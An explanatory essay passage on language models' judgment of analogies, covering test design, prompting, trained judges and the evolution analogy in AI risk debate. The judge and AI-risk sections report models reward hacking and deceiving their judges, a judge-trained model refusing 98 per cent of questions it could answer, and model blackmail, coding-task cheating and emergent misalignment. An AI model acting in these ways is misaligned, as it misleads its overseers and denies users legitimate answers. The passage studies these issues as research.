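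These questions had answers that a model could have learned. The question of whether Vietnam is like Korea has no such answer, so a model might change its judgment more easily when a user insists that the two are alike. That change might also be right if the user has given a good reason, so a test of this pressure would have to compare the effects of good reasons and mere insistence.

### A test made for analogies

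None of these tests measures whether a model's verdict on an analogy depends on the relation that the conclusion needs. The most direct way to find out is to change only that relation. Suppose an analogy compares a razor company, whose customers buy its blades, to a firm that sells drones, and concludes that selling more drones will bring the firm more income from batteries.

| Version | What the text states about the drone firm | Conclusion | Right verdict |
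|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Owners buy new batteries from the firm | More battery income | Holds |
| Relation changed | Owners buy new batteries from other shops | More battery income | Fails |
| Detail changed | As in the original, but the drones inspect roofs instead of crops | More battery income | Holds |
| Conclusion reversed | Owners buy new batteries from the firm | No more battery income | Fails |
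| Relation left out | Nothing about where owners buy batteries | More battery income | Unknown |

The first two versions form a matched pair with almost identical wording, so surface similarity can't explain a correct answer to both. A model should get credit only if it judges both correctly. A model that accepted every analogy would get half of these items right but none of the pairs, and one that guessed "holds" or "fails" at random would get a quarter of the pairs. The roof version identifies models that respond to any change.

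Reversing the conclusion tests whether a model judges the inference or just the resemblance. Razors and drones are equally similar in both versions, so a model that accepts both conclusions has ignored what the comparison is supposed to prove. Researchers could also ask separate copies of the model for the probability of each conclusion, as in ACCoRD, and check whether the two probabilities add up to 1.

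Other items should offer several sources, sometimes with no sound one among them, and the instructions should say that the model may reject them all. The strategy study had no such items. Some items should appear three times, once with no opinion from the user, once with the user in favour of the analogy and once with the user against it.

The test would need many different causal structures rather than many runs of the same few. With 100 independent pairs, a score of 80 per cent would have a margin of error of about eight points. Experts should judge each item independently before discussing it, and results for items they still dispute should be reported separately rather than discarded. At least some items should stay unpublished, like the reference questions for Calvo Figueras and Agerri's test set, so that developers can't train on them.

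Constructed texts like these supply the deciding fact or deliberately leave it out, whereas a real strategist has to find it. Researchers could test that step by recording models' verdicts on comparisons that companies are acting on now, with a probability for each conclusion, and scoring them later. They could score the drone maker's case after a year of hourly pricing, when its invoices show how many hours customers flew.

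## Can prompting or training improve a model's judgment of analogies?

Researchers have tried to improve how models judge analogies by changing the prompt, adding a separate program to align the two cases, and training the model further. However, many of their experiments measure whether a model solves more problems, which can happen without it getting better at judging analogies.

### Asking for differences and correspondences

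Inani and colleagues tested a prompt that makes a model contrast the options before choosing. The model read one of their 18 story problems and wrote hints for answering it, then received the hints along with the question. For the story of the underpaid teacher, the model wrote that the sailor in one option takes revenge for an unfair decision, while in the other he acts out of impatience. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

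| | Ordinary prompt | With the model's own hints |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85 | 92 |
| GPT-4o | 82 | 89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70 | 74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65 | 75 |

These scores measure judgment, and all four models improved. But with 18 problems, GPT-4o's gain amounts to about one more correct answer. The ordinary prompt also allowed only a one-word answer, so writing anything first might have helped as much as contrasting the stories. The published template for writing hints puts the right story first, and Lewis and Mitchell had found that GPT-4 was right 89 per cent of the time when the right story came first and 61 per cent when it came second. If Inani and colleagues kept to that order, some of the hints may have favoured the right story because of its position.

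Asking a small model for explicit correspondences can make it worse at judging analogies. When Khojasteh and colleagues prompted Qwen3-8B to infer each story's message, it got 88 per cent of ARN's near analogies right and 47 per cent of the far ones. When they prompted it to match the stories' events instead, it got 52 per cent of each right. The gap between near and far analogies disappeared only because the model was close to guessing on both.

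*SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026), a public competition, compared many more prompts. Entrants had to decide which of two plot summaries was more like a third in its events, outcome and theme. In an example from the instructions, Anna loses her purse and Dan returns it. The better match is a story in which Karen returns a ring that Alex lost while swimming. In the other story, Brian finds his own backpack. The organisers kept only items on which two language models had disagreed.

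A simple prompt to GPT-4o-mini scored 67 per cent. The winning system scored 78 per cent, about what the organisers estimate for a single human annotator. It asked one model the same question several times and took the majority answer. When the votes were split, it compared events, outcomes and themes separately. One team reported a large improvement from step-by-step reasoning, while another found that longer reasoning lowered its score.

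Like ARN, the competition tests only whether a model recognises similar stories. People also found the task hard, with the first two annotators disagreeing on 406 of 1,237 items.

### Recalling an example first

*Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (2023), by Michihiro Yasunaga and colleagues, introduced analogical prompting, in which a model recalls a few related problems and their solutions before solving a new one.

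Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant or Random*, tested whether the examples have to be related to the problem. GPT-3.5 solved 54.9 per cent of mathematics problems when it first wrote questions about biology, such as how photosynthesis works, and 52.4 per cent when it first wrote related mathematics problems. On five other reasoning tasks, related examples worked slightly better than biology examples (63.2 per cent compared with 61.7 per cent).

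The likely reason is that the related problems were harder, so the model made more mistakes in its own examples. It correctly solved 62 per cent of a sample of its related problems, compared with 86 per cent of its random mathematics problems. When the researchers replaced its answers with GPT-4's, related examples gave the best result on the harder mathematics test (44.4 per cent, against 40.0 for random ones). A relevant example can therefore help if the model gets it right. The same caution applies when a strategist asks a model to recall a precedent before giving advice.

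Almost all of these tasks test problem solving rather than judgment. In the task closest to judging, the model had to decide whether deductive arguments were valid. It scored between 51 and 53 per cent with every kind of example, about the same as guessing.

*Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* (2026) describes a way to give a model a relation without using a prompt. A function vector is a list of numbers, taken from a model's internal processing, that represents a relation between words. Adding combinations of fine-tuned vectors improved models' completion of far analogies, such as "blindness is to sight as poverty is to wealth", by 14.5 to 20.5 per cent, depending on the model. Performance on near analogies hardly changed. This experiment too measured how well models complete analogies, and did not ask them to reject bad ones.

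### YARN

Khojasteh and colleagues built YARN (Yielding Abstractions for Reasoning in Narratives) so that a language model could prepare the kind of descriptions that SME's designers had to write by hand. It compares stories in three steps:

1. A language model splits each story into short phrases, one for each event, and puts them in chronological order.
2. The model describes the events in more general terms.
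3. A separate program matches the events of one story with those of the other and scores the result.

One of ARN's stories is about an overworked employee. Part of YARN's description of it looks like this:

```
Event                            Concept           Evaluation   Place in story
Johnny had too many projects     tasks workload    struggle     main event
Johnny was stressed              emotion stress    struggle     challenge
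Johnny kept working hard         work dedication   effort       action
Johnny's boss offered a raise    work reward       gain         conclusion
```

YARN can also merge the events at each place in the story into one phrase, such as "reward for dedication". To match two stories, the program scores pairs of events by how similar their descriptions are. It starts from a high-scoring pair and keeps adding others, matching each event at most once. It then chooses the candidate story with the highest total score.

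The table shows the percentage of correct answers with Qwen3-8B. The short stories come from another test, StoryAnalogy, and have four options each.

| | Short stories | ARN, near analogies | ARN, far analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Prompt: infer each story's message | 44 | 88 | 47 |
| Prompt: match the events | 37 | 52 | 52 |
| Prompt: match the events, reasoning first | 41 | 79 | 42 |
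| Matching program without abstraction | 17 | 67 | 24 |
| YARN with concepts | 41 | 67 | 46 |
| YARN with concepts and evaluations | 46 | 63 | 47 |

Abstraction clearly helps the matching program, nearly doubling its score on far analogies. But whether YARN beats direct prompting depends on the prompt. It beats both event-matching prompts on the short stories, and it beats the one with reasoning on far analogies. Asking the same model for each story's message works about as well as YARN on the short stories and far analogies, and much better on near analogies. None of these methods reliably beat guessing on far analogies.

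One version of YARN beat chance in all four of ARN's combinations of near and far. It reduced each story to a single phrase, leaving no events to match, so the improvement came from the abstraction alone.

Errors remain at every step. The model sometimes invented events, such as a husband's decision to stay with his wife. It shortened "Their second anniversary is tomorrow" to "relationship-anniversary", which misses that the anniversary is a happy ending after hardship. The matching program can rate "reward for hard work" and "rejection after hard work" as similar because they share words, even though the difference between reward and rejection decides whether the stories are analogous. Some of ARN's stories illustrate the same proverb with opposite events, so matching similar events one-to-one can't capture the analogy.

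### Training a judge on expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a 2026 post from the team behind the LMCA dataset of rated critiques, describes fine-tuning Qwen 3.6-27B to predict the experts' ratings.

The model answers with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing any reasoning. It first assigns a probability to each possible digit, and the team takes the weighted average of the digits as the model's rating. This method suits the data, which consists mostly of numbers, with few written explanations from the experts.

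Training the model only to get the average right would have allowed odd solutions. A model could produce an average of 6 by giving 9 a probability of two-thirds and 0 a probability of one-third, although it would then consider 6 itself impossible. The team instead trained it towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating. With an expert rating of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 (chosen here for illustration), the target would be:

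```
digit          3      4      5      6      7      8      9
probability   0.00   0.05   0.24   0.40   0.24   0.05   0.00

loss = − sum over digits of  target probability × log(model's probability)
```

A near miss therefore costs the model less than a wild one, which makes sense because the experts are themselves uncertain.

The team divided the critiques into training and test sets in five different ways and trained a new copy of the model on each split. After three epochs, or passes through the training set, ranking error on the test critiques had fallen in all five. This closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8. On one split, the team also trained a model for twelve epochs:

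| Ranking error on split 4 | Before training | 3 epochs | 12 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin translation | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

The longer, twelve-epoch training halved the error, even with a quarter of the training positions set aside and only 262 critiques instead of 343. This suggests that the model already had much of the ability and needed few examples to use it, but the result comes from a single split.

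Most of the improvement came from recognising very weak critiques. In one test set, the expert had rated 58 critiques written by language models at 0.1 or lower. The original model rated 29 per cent of them at 0.9 or higher, and the trained model rated none that high. For equally weak critiques by people, the share fell from 10 per cent to zero. The ranking also improved. Lower ratings across the board could have produced the drop in high ratings, but not the better ranking.

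The trained model might have learned to reject text written in the fluent, confident style of machine writing. The team tested this with reworded critiques, and the model still did better than the original. With Mandarin translations, it did worse than the original on two of the five splits. The result after twelve epochs of training suggests that too little training was part of the problem.

Rewording hardly changed either model's ratings, even those of the original model, which had overrated many weak critiques. So stable ratings don't show that a model is following the argument. Both models could be relying on something else that rewording doesn't change, such as the kind of objection a critique makes.

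These results show that a few hundred ratings can bring a model's judgments closer to those of one careful expert, Emery Cooper, who supplied nearly all the ratings in LMCA's first release. The team did not test analogies separately, so it is unclear whether the model became better at judging them. Rejecting obviously bad critiques is also easier than deciding which of two plausible precedents holds, and a strategist is more likely to need help with the second task.

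### What happens when a model trains against the judge

The team hopes to use such judges to train other models to reason better. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the judge overrates some bad arguments, the model can raise its score by writing more of them. The team expects this problem, known as reward hacking, to be a major challenge.

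A judge can do well on a test and still be easy to exploit, because the test contains a fixed set of arguments while a model in training keeps producing new ones. Suppose each weak critique has the same independent chance of getting 0.9 or higher:

```
original judge:  29% get through
                 chance that at least one of 4 does   = 1 − 0.71^4  ≈ 75%

trained judge:   0 of 58 got through, so the true rate could still be about 5%
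                 chance that at least one of 50 does  = 1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%
```

Training then reinforces whichever attempts succeed, so later ones are more likely to get through.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained small judges to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, then used them to train other models. Those models easily exploited judges that gave ratings without reasoning first. Models trained with reasoning judges got high ratings even from gpt-oss-120b, but they did so by writing answers that deceived language-model judges, including those used in a popular benchmark. The fine-tuned Qwen judge rates without reasoning, and models exploited that kind of judge most easily. Checking the results with a second language model might not reveal this exploitation.

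A judge can also cause harm by being too strict. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", using another model's verdicts as the reward. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The model trained on its verdicts then refused to answer 98 per cent of new questions about such capitals that it had previously answered correctly. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model answered 94 per cent of the refused questions correctly, so it had not forgotten the answers.

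Overall accuracy and the share of refusals did not reveal the problem. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent it, because the judges had similar doubts. The judges' knowledge about individual answers hardly carried over to new questions.

That experiment used questions of fact, and nobody appears to have repeated it with analogies. But a model trained with a judge that rejects slightly too many comparisons between distant fields could plausibly learn to reject nearly all of them. Developers would be more likely to notice this if they reported results separately for near and far analogies and for sound and unsound ones.

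### Training with hard distractors

A model can learn from pairs of analogous texts, along with distractors, instead of from a judge's ratings. In the largest recent example, *Cross-Pollination Retrieval*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained search programs to find papers on other topics whose ideas could help solve a given research problem.

The researchers drew their examples from citations in which a paper had used an idea from another topic. For example, the 2015 paper that introduced diffusion models, which learn to generate data such as images, cites a 1997 physics paper. The diffusion method gradually converts complex data into a simple form, much as the physics method moves a system from one equilibrium state to another. A language model checked whether the two problems shared at least one relation and whether the cited idea helped to solve the new problem. It rejected about 91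 per cent of the citations between topics at the first check.

Each of the 10,573 training pairs came with nine papers that looked relevant but that the language model had judged unhelpful. Some of these papers shared a topic with the research problem, some with the right answer, and some with neither. A program therefore couldn't succeed just by choosing the least similar paper, as it could on ARN's hardest items.

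Before training, the program Qwen3-Embedding-4B ranked the right paper in the top ten of 151 for 17 per cent of problems. After training, it did so for 69 per cent. Guessing would give 7 per cent. When the researchers left one of four broad areas of science, such as health, out of the training, the program still improved by 38 to 54 percentage points in that area. Training also improved a standard ranking score on AnaloBench, a test of analogous stories, by up to 33 per cent. For two of the three programs, most of the gain on AnaloBench disappeared when they were trained without the hard distractors, which is good evidence that training with the distractors made them rely less on topic.

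Other attempts to train models on stories have had less clear results. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes small fine-tuned models that did better than the much larger LLaMA-65B on one measure of story analogy, though their agreement with people left room for improvement. In the part of the SemEval competition where programs had to represent each story separately, the best fine-tuned system scored 70.5 per cent and the best system without fine-tuning scored 72 per cent.

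Jung and colleagues' results are more about finding analogies than judging them. Every list contained a right answer. A language model decided which papers were useful, although its decisions agreed well with one human annotator's. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a general language model without this training, did better than any of the trained programs, putting the right paper in the top ten 81 per cent of the time. It is too slow to read a whole library, so it makes sense to search with a trained program and use a larger model to compare the candidates.

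### Analogies for scientific ideas

*Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (Shen, Druckmann and Zou, May 2026) uses explicit correspondences to generate ideas. A model lists the objects and relations in a biomedical problem, finds a problem in another field with some of the same relations, and looks for a solution there. In one analogy, an implant releasing a cancer drug corresponds to a leaking underground tank, and the healthy tissue corresponds to a protected water supply. The suggested solution was a program that predicts how pollution spreads through groundwater.

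The method produced more varied and novel solutions than asking directly for ideas from other fields. The quality of the analogies is harder to establish. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated them for the distance between the two fields, novelty and structural depth (how well defined and meaningful the correspondences are). To check these ratings, biomedical AI researchers looked at 20 pairs of analogies for each of the three qualities. Each pair had one analogy that Claude had rated highly and one that it had rated poorly.

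| | Agreement with Claude | Agreement between people (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between fields | 89% | 0.45 |
| Novelty | 76% | 0.33 |
| Structural depth | 60% | −0.13 |

Of the three ratings, only structural depth bears on soundness. Excluding votes that the two analogies were about equal, 60 per cent is about 21 of 35 votes, which could easily happen by chance. The people also agreed with one another less than chance would predict, even though the pairs came from opposite ends of Claude's ratings and should have been easy to tell apart. The ratings therefore support the claim that the analogies were distant and novel, but not that they were structurally good.

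In a separate comparison, people judged 67 per cent of the method's solutions reasonable, compared with 86 per cent of those from a prompt that asked for ideas from other fields without requiring an analogy. The extra novelty seems to have made the solutions less likely to be reasonable.

The strongest evidence comes from testing the ideas. For a problem about how cells respond to drugs, the model drew an analogy with consumers who respond differently to the same economic policy, whom economists describe as a mixture of subgroups. Adding the economists' method to an existing program reduced the program's error in predicting the spread of responses from 1.65 to 0.13. On its own, the method predicted the average response much worse than the existing program.

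In another case, a method of accounting for position in short strands of genetic material came from an analogy with chess, where a piece's value depends on its square. The method improved a simple model's predictions on most of the datasets tested.

As with meperidine, test results now support these methods, so the analogies are no longer needed. But Shen and colleagues chose one promising solution for each of four problems, so the successes don't show what share of the model's analogies would have passed a test.

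## How have comparisons with evolution and animals fared in AI risk argument?

Shen and colleagues had data to test whether an idea from economics helped predict how cells respond to drugs. Nobody has such data about AI systems far more capable than today's, so people who argue over whether those systems would endanger humanity have often reasoned from familiar cases, such as human evolution and captive chimpanzees.

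### The argument from evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have long used evolution to argue that developers may not get the AI they train for. The argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection favoured reproductive fitness, which is roughly success in passing on genes.
2. It produced humans, who make plans and pursue goals but mostly want other things. Some choose not to have children.
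3. Developers also create an AI by selecting for a measured result.
4. So an AI trained towards one goal may end up pursuing another.

The third step refers to gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network. A program scores the network's output and calculates how a small change in each of the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would affect the score. The program then adjusts all the parameters slightly to improve the score. The score depends only on what the network does, so two networks with different goals can score equally well.

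The comparison has a modest role in Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, where it introduces the idea of a trained system that searches for ways to reach a goal of its own. In a footnote they call it an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and they don't expect it to survive close scrutiny. They also give an example that doesn't need evolution. Developers train an agent to reach the door in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. Two goals would then earn the same reward:

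```
                               Goal: reach     Goal: reach
                               a door          something red
Training: red door                 1               1
Later:    blue door                1               0
Later:    red object, no door      0               1
```

Training can't distinguish the two goals, so the agent might learn either. If it learned to seek red things, it would walk past the blue door, and do so competently.

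### Possible or likely?

Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, separated two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that humans regularly trade fitness off against other things they value, which he hoped nobody would dispute. The second is that if an AI valued goodness only in the way that humans value fitness, the future would not be particularly good. He acknowledged that the second is more open to argument.

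In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however it is trained (quoted in Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, 2025). They support this by arguing that it would have been hard to predict from natural selection alone that people would come to enjoy ice cream.

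A single case can show that something is possible, but showing that it is likely requires either many cases or a cause that operates in both evolution and AI training. Evolution has produced only one species that builds computers, so there is only one case. In *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, peralice (2026) therefore accepts the weak form of the argument, that a selection process can produce something with different goals, and rejects anything stronger.

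Even the claim that humans depart from what evolution selected for depends on how one describes human evolution, the source of the analogy. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence was a success by evolution's measure, because it enormously increased the number of humans. The essay adds that if intelligent species usually stopped reproducing, we should find traces of intelligent dinosaurs that suddenly died out, or ruined cities built by early relatives of the elephant. But we would also find no such remains if this kind of intelligence had evolved only once, so their absence is weak evidence about what usually happens to intelligent species.

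One commenter on peralice's essay observed that people have far more babies than chance would produce, but far fewer than they could. Whether that counts as a success or a failure for evolution depends on the standard. The shortfall matters more to someone who wants an AI to share human values closely, while the population figures might reassure someone who only fears extinction.

*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that evolution never selected humans for fitness as such, so humans who don't want it haven't failed to learn a target. It concludes that if the analogy holds at all, AIs should be more likely to do what developers select them for. A reply accepted most of the essay's facts about evolution but disagreed about what carries over to AI, and still found natural selection a reasonable analogy.

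### Separate training runs

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope disputed the mapping between human evolution and AI training. He argued that people who cite contraception and ice cream treat the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as the place where the trained system went wrong. In his view, this fails because no one who grew up in the ancestral environment was then moved to the modern one. Each person's brain learns throughout life from its own surroundings, so ancestral and modern humans are products of separate training runs.

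In the maze example, a modern human is more like a new agent trained among blue doors from the start than like the agent that trained on red doors and then met a blue one. Any difference in the two agents' behavior would be unsurprising and would reveal little about how either would cope with a change after training. Pope considers learning within a lifetime a closer comparison with AI training, though he adds that being more informative than evolution is a very low bar.

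Pope's main target was a prediction by Soares called the "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new fields and the methods that kept its goals in line stop working. Supporters of this idea point out that human abilities also leapt ahead after a long period of slow evolution. Pope thinks culture explains the leap. Animals lose nearly everything they learn when they die, while humans can pass some of it on. His rough figures show how much difference this could make:

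```
2 brain updates per second for 20 years     ≈ 1.2 billion updates
if culture preserves 1/10,000 of the gains  ≈ 120,000 updates' worth
evolution in the same 20 years              = 1 update
```

AI developers put most of their computing into training one large network and keep it, rather than deleting it after billions of learning steps and adjusting the design slightly. AI training therefore has no counterpart to the resource that culture suddenly released in humans, and Pope inferred that evolution gives no reason to expect a similar leap in AI. He still thought AI progress might speed up suddenly for other reasons, such as AI systems doing AI research.

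To illustrate the objection, he imagined a car company, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because the insane space clowns who run it use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn nothing from its record, because their cars don't share the cause of the explosions. The comparison again fails on Hesse's vertical relation, since EVO-Inc.'s cars match ordinary cars in every feature except the one that causes the explosions.

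### How close must the parallel be?

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, since the causes always differ somewhat. It argues that even the EVO-Inc. example would be informative, because if the company had dominated the market while fitting landmines to its cars, people would have learned something about how far to trust companies with safety.

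Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, also proposed a test. He imagined that human abilities had grown slowly and steadily over millions of years, and that people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. Anyone who learned this, he argued, would surely feel more relaxed about AI. He concluded that if that history would be evidence against the danger, the actual history must be evidence for it.

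Pope's answer to Mowshowitz was that such a world is nearly impossible. He put the point in terms of probability. What matters is how likely the human leap would have been if optimisation processes had no general tendency to produce such leaps. Suppose the leap was certain if they do have that tendency:

```
change in the odds of a general tendency
    = P(leap | tendency) / P(leap | no tendency)

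leap very unlikely without it:   1 / 0.05  = odds rise 20 times
an even chance without it:       1 / 0.5   = odds double
certain without it (Pope):       1 / 1     = no change
```

The values 0.05 and 0.5 are only illustrations, but they show how Pope and Mowshowitz can follow the same rule and reach different answers. Pope thinks conditions peculiar to evolution made the leap inevitable, so it is not evidence about AI. Mowshowitz accepted that a sufficiently inevitable leap would not be evidence, and that people should then discuss the mechanisms that made it inevitable, but he wasn't convinced that it was.

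Mowshowitz and Pope also disagree about which mechanisms are shared. Mowshowitz thinks that AI systems contributing to AI research closely resemble humans working out how to teach other humans, the process Pope credits with the leap. Pope thinks the similarity is low. He also denies that the degree of similarity settles anything. He wants a causal model of each process, and would apply evidence from one to the other only through the parts they share.

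Pope gives an example of an inference that he thinks carries over. Human brains learn from far less text than GPT-4 needed, so some design must exist that learns from less data. The inference works because it claims only that such a design is possible, and the brain shows that it is. Evolution supports the weak claim about goals in the same way.

The point about separate training runs did not reassure Mowshowitz either. If people's values depend heavily on what their brains learn from, an AI's values may depend just as heavily on the details of its training, which developers keep changing. Pope's comparison removes one reason to expect failure without giving a reason to expect success.

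### Genomes, childhoods and dogs

Barnett and colleagues, who work on AI at the company Mechanize, focus mainly on what natural selection and gradient descent can each change. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what an organism learns during its life, whereas gradient descent changes every parameter of the network that produces the behaviour. They therefore compare gradient descent to a human upbringing, in which training does produce the values it aims for. For example, a person who grows up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will predictably come to condemn it too.

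The comparison leaves out the drives that a human baby brings to its upbringing, including an interest in other people's approval. A new neural network has no such drives. The example supports the claim that training can instil a particular opinion in a creature with those drives. The conclusion about AI also requires that training can instil the drives themselves, or succeed without them.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference between genomes and parameters but think it makes matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of their book's online supplement, they describe the genome as a bottleneck:

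```
3 billion DNA bases × 2 bits each = 6 billion bits = 750 megabytes
```

The genome has too little room for complete instructions on seeming friendly while acting selfishly, so natural selection took the simpler route of producing people who really were good friends. Gradient descent has room to encode vast numbers of conversational patterns, so it can produce a model that talks like a friend without being one. As they point out, a person can predict what someone drunk will say without getting drunk.

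Both sides agree on a difference between the cases but draw opposite conclusions from it. A difference counts for or against an analogy only once someone has established what effect it has. Here, that means finding out whether finer control over a network gives developers better control over its goals. McGeorge Bundy's list of differences between the French and American positions in Vietnam also lacked this step.

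*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the book, proposes dog breeding instead. Breeders choose the environment and the traits they reward, as developers do, whereas nobody chose either for early humans. The results of dog breeding are fairly encouraging, since many breeds rarely attack people unprompted. But dogs might be a poor model for something much cleverer than its owners, according to the essay, because superintelligent dogs might replace humanity with owners who would play with them more.

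Here are the main positions with the relation that each conclusion needs.

| Position | Conclusion | Relation that AI training must have |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | An AI will almost certainly want something else | Selecting for outward behaviour leaves the inner goal largely open |
| Mowshowitz | Evolution is some evidence of danger | A learner can outgrow the process meant to control it |
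| Pope | Evolution is no evidence about AI training | None from evolution: the causes of the human leap are absent |
| Barnett and colleagues | Training predictably shapes what an AI cares about | Direct changes to the network tie its motives to the training data |
| *Selective breeding* | Developers have good prospects of success | Choosing what to reward gives control over what develops |

Most of these relations are claims about gradient descent that somebody could investigate without mentioning apes, children or dogs.

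### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

In 2024, before he and his colleagues replied to the book, Matthew Barnett argued more broadly that people choose analogies about AI risk for the picture they evoke. His main example came from a podcast interview with Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, who compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. She said the animal may be cute, but it is alien to you and could tear off your face when it grows up, however well you raise it.

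Barnett questioned the comparison of AI to a chimpanzee, asking why it was not to a golden retriever. The chimpanzee can show that a friendly young creature may become dangerous, but he saw no reason to prefer it as a guide to what AI will probably be like. He made the same complaint about comparisons with evolution, which people use to suggest that goals go wrong, when they could have chosen learning within a human lifetime instead.

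Barnett collected other examples. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had said that building superior AI was "sort of like" inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves. The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, compared studying today's models to studying sea snails in order to predict octopuses that don't exist yet. Barnett thought such comparisons establish almost nothing about real AI systems but leave people feeling that they have a model of one. He expected developers to deliberately shape AI systems to fill human roles, under growing regulation, and he offered this as a rival picture, not as an argument.

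Barnett had no objection to analogies that explain a concept or convey a feeling. But he thought people using one as evidence should look for every relevant case and find out how often the result occurs. This is difficult for animals raised by humans because the answer depends on whether one counts individuals or species. Counting individuals would make the danger look tiny, because dogs vastly outnumber captive chimpanzees, while counting species would give wild animals far more weight. Neither method establishes which group an AI belongs to.

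Golden retrievers, though, are safe mainly because breeders selected their ancestors for good temper over many generations, and a chimpanzee's upbringing can't replace that history. The choice between the two animals therefore depends on whether someone thinks training shapes an AI's motives from the start, as the retriever comparison assumes, or only makes it act friendly.

Several of Barnett's critics defended analogies because they compress a whole view into a few words, which can quickly show two people where they disagree. One critic added that most people need something concrete, and suggested always presenting an analogy alongside a plausible rival. Wiblin and Cotra had discussed a rival analogy, Google Maps, which does what its designers intended. Cotra rejected it because nobody writes an AI's behaviour line by line as engineers wrote Google Maps. Barnett replied that few serious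 optimists think of AI that way, so the interview had compared the chimpanzee analogy with a weak alternative.

Another critic made the same complaint about Barnett, calling his picture "reasoning by analogy with extra steps" because he had not given a detailed model or concrete predictions. Barnett had called it a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, but extrapolating from today's models to later ones also means treating one case as a guide to another.

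That is a fair objection to the word "straightforward", but the two kinds of comparison still differ in how easily people can check them. Today's language models are a near source for future ones, and researchers can run experiments on them and see whether each new model continues the trend. They can't observe in advance whether the trend will hold once a system is capable enough to resist correction, which is where pessimists expect it to fail.

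In Russell's "gorilla problem", gorillas are stronger than humans, yet their fate depends on us because we are more intelligent, and people might one day depend on a more intelligent AI in the same way. *The selfish machine* objects that natural selection shaped both humans and gorillas, and asks why an AI without that history would want to dominate anyone. But people harm gorillas partly by clearing forest for farms, which requires no wish to dominate them. The comparison requires that the AI's goals conflict with ours, whatever their origin. It shows what might follow from such a conflict but gives no reason to expect one.

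### What remains without evolution?

The removal test, which involves taking away an analogy and checking what still supports the conclusion, gives different results for different parts of the argument. The claim that training can produce unintended goals or behaviour no longer depends on the comparison with evolution. The red-door example already made the claim plausible, and experiments on language models have since provided direct evidence of unintended behaviour.

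In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it answered coding requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. On a broader set, the figure was about 6 per cent. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

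The experiment shows that training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far beyond that task. It doesn't show that ordinary training fails, because the researchers deliberately trained the model on bad conduct. It also doesn't clearly favour any of the analogies. *Selective breeding* cites emergent misalignment as a sign that models are strange in their own way, since people's values don't usually change so much after a few recent rewards. The essay concludes that no comparison can replace studying the models.

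Peralice uses wars to make a similar point. Most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, which is a reasonable starting point for predicting the next one. But it would be absurd to estimate casualties in the Russo-Ukrainian war that way, because even poor evidence about that war is better than an average over others. Peralice thinks the comparison with evolution may have been a sensible guide in 2005, but that evidence about trained models has now replaced it.

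How often training goes wrong today therefore needs to be studied directly, but the two sides interpret the evidence differently. Yudkowsky and Soares see signs of alien drives in incidents such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are thoroughly human, that such behaviour is rare in models, and that models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as developers found and fixed problems.

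Yudkowsky and Soares discount the friendly behaviour because developers train models to talk that way. They argue, without mentioning evolution, that many goals could make an AI play a friendly role, and that most of those goals would lead to disaster if a powerful AI pursued them. But Barnett and colleagues point out that most conceivable motives for bringing cookies to the office aren't generous either, and nobody concludes that a colleague who brings them is a poisoner. The number of possible bad goals matters only if training has no strong tendency to produce good ones.

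| Claim | Main support without evolution |
|---|---|
| Training can have effects that developers didn't intend | The red-door example and experiments such as Betley's |
| Current training often has dangerous effects | Tests and incidents, which the two sides interpret differently |
| A far more capable AI would lose the intended goals | Extrapolation from current models and theory, with no direct test |
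| It would almost certainly lose them | Theory about which goals training tends to pick |

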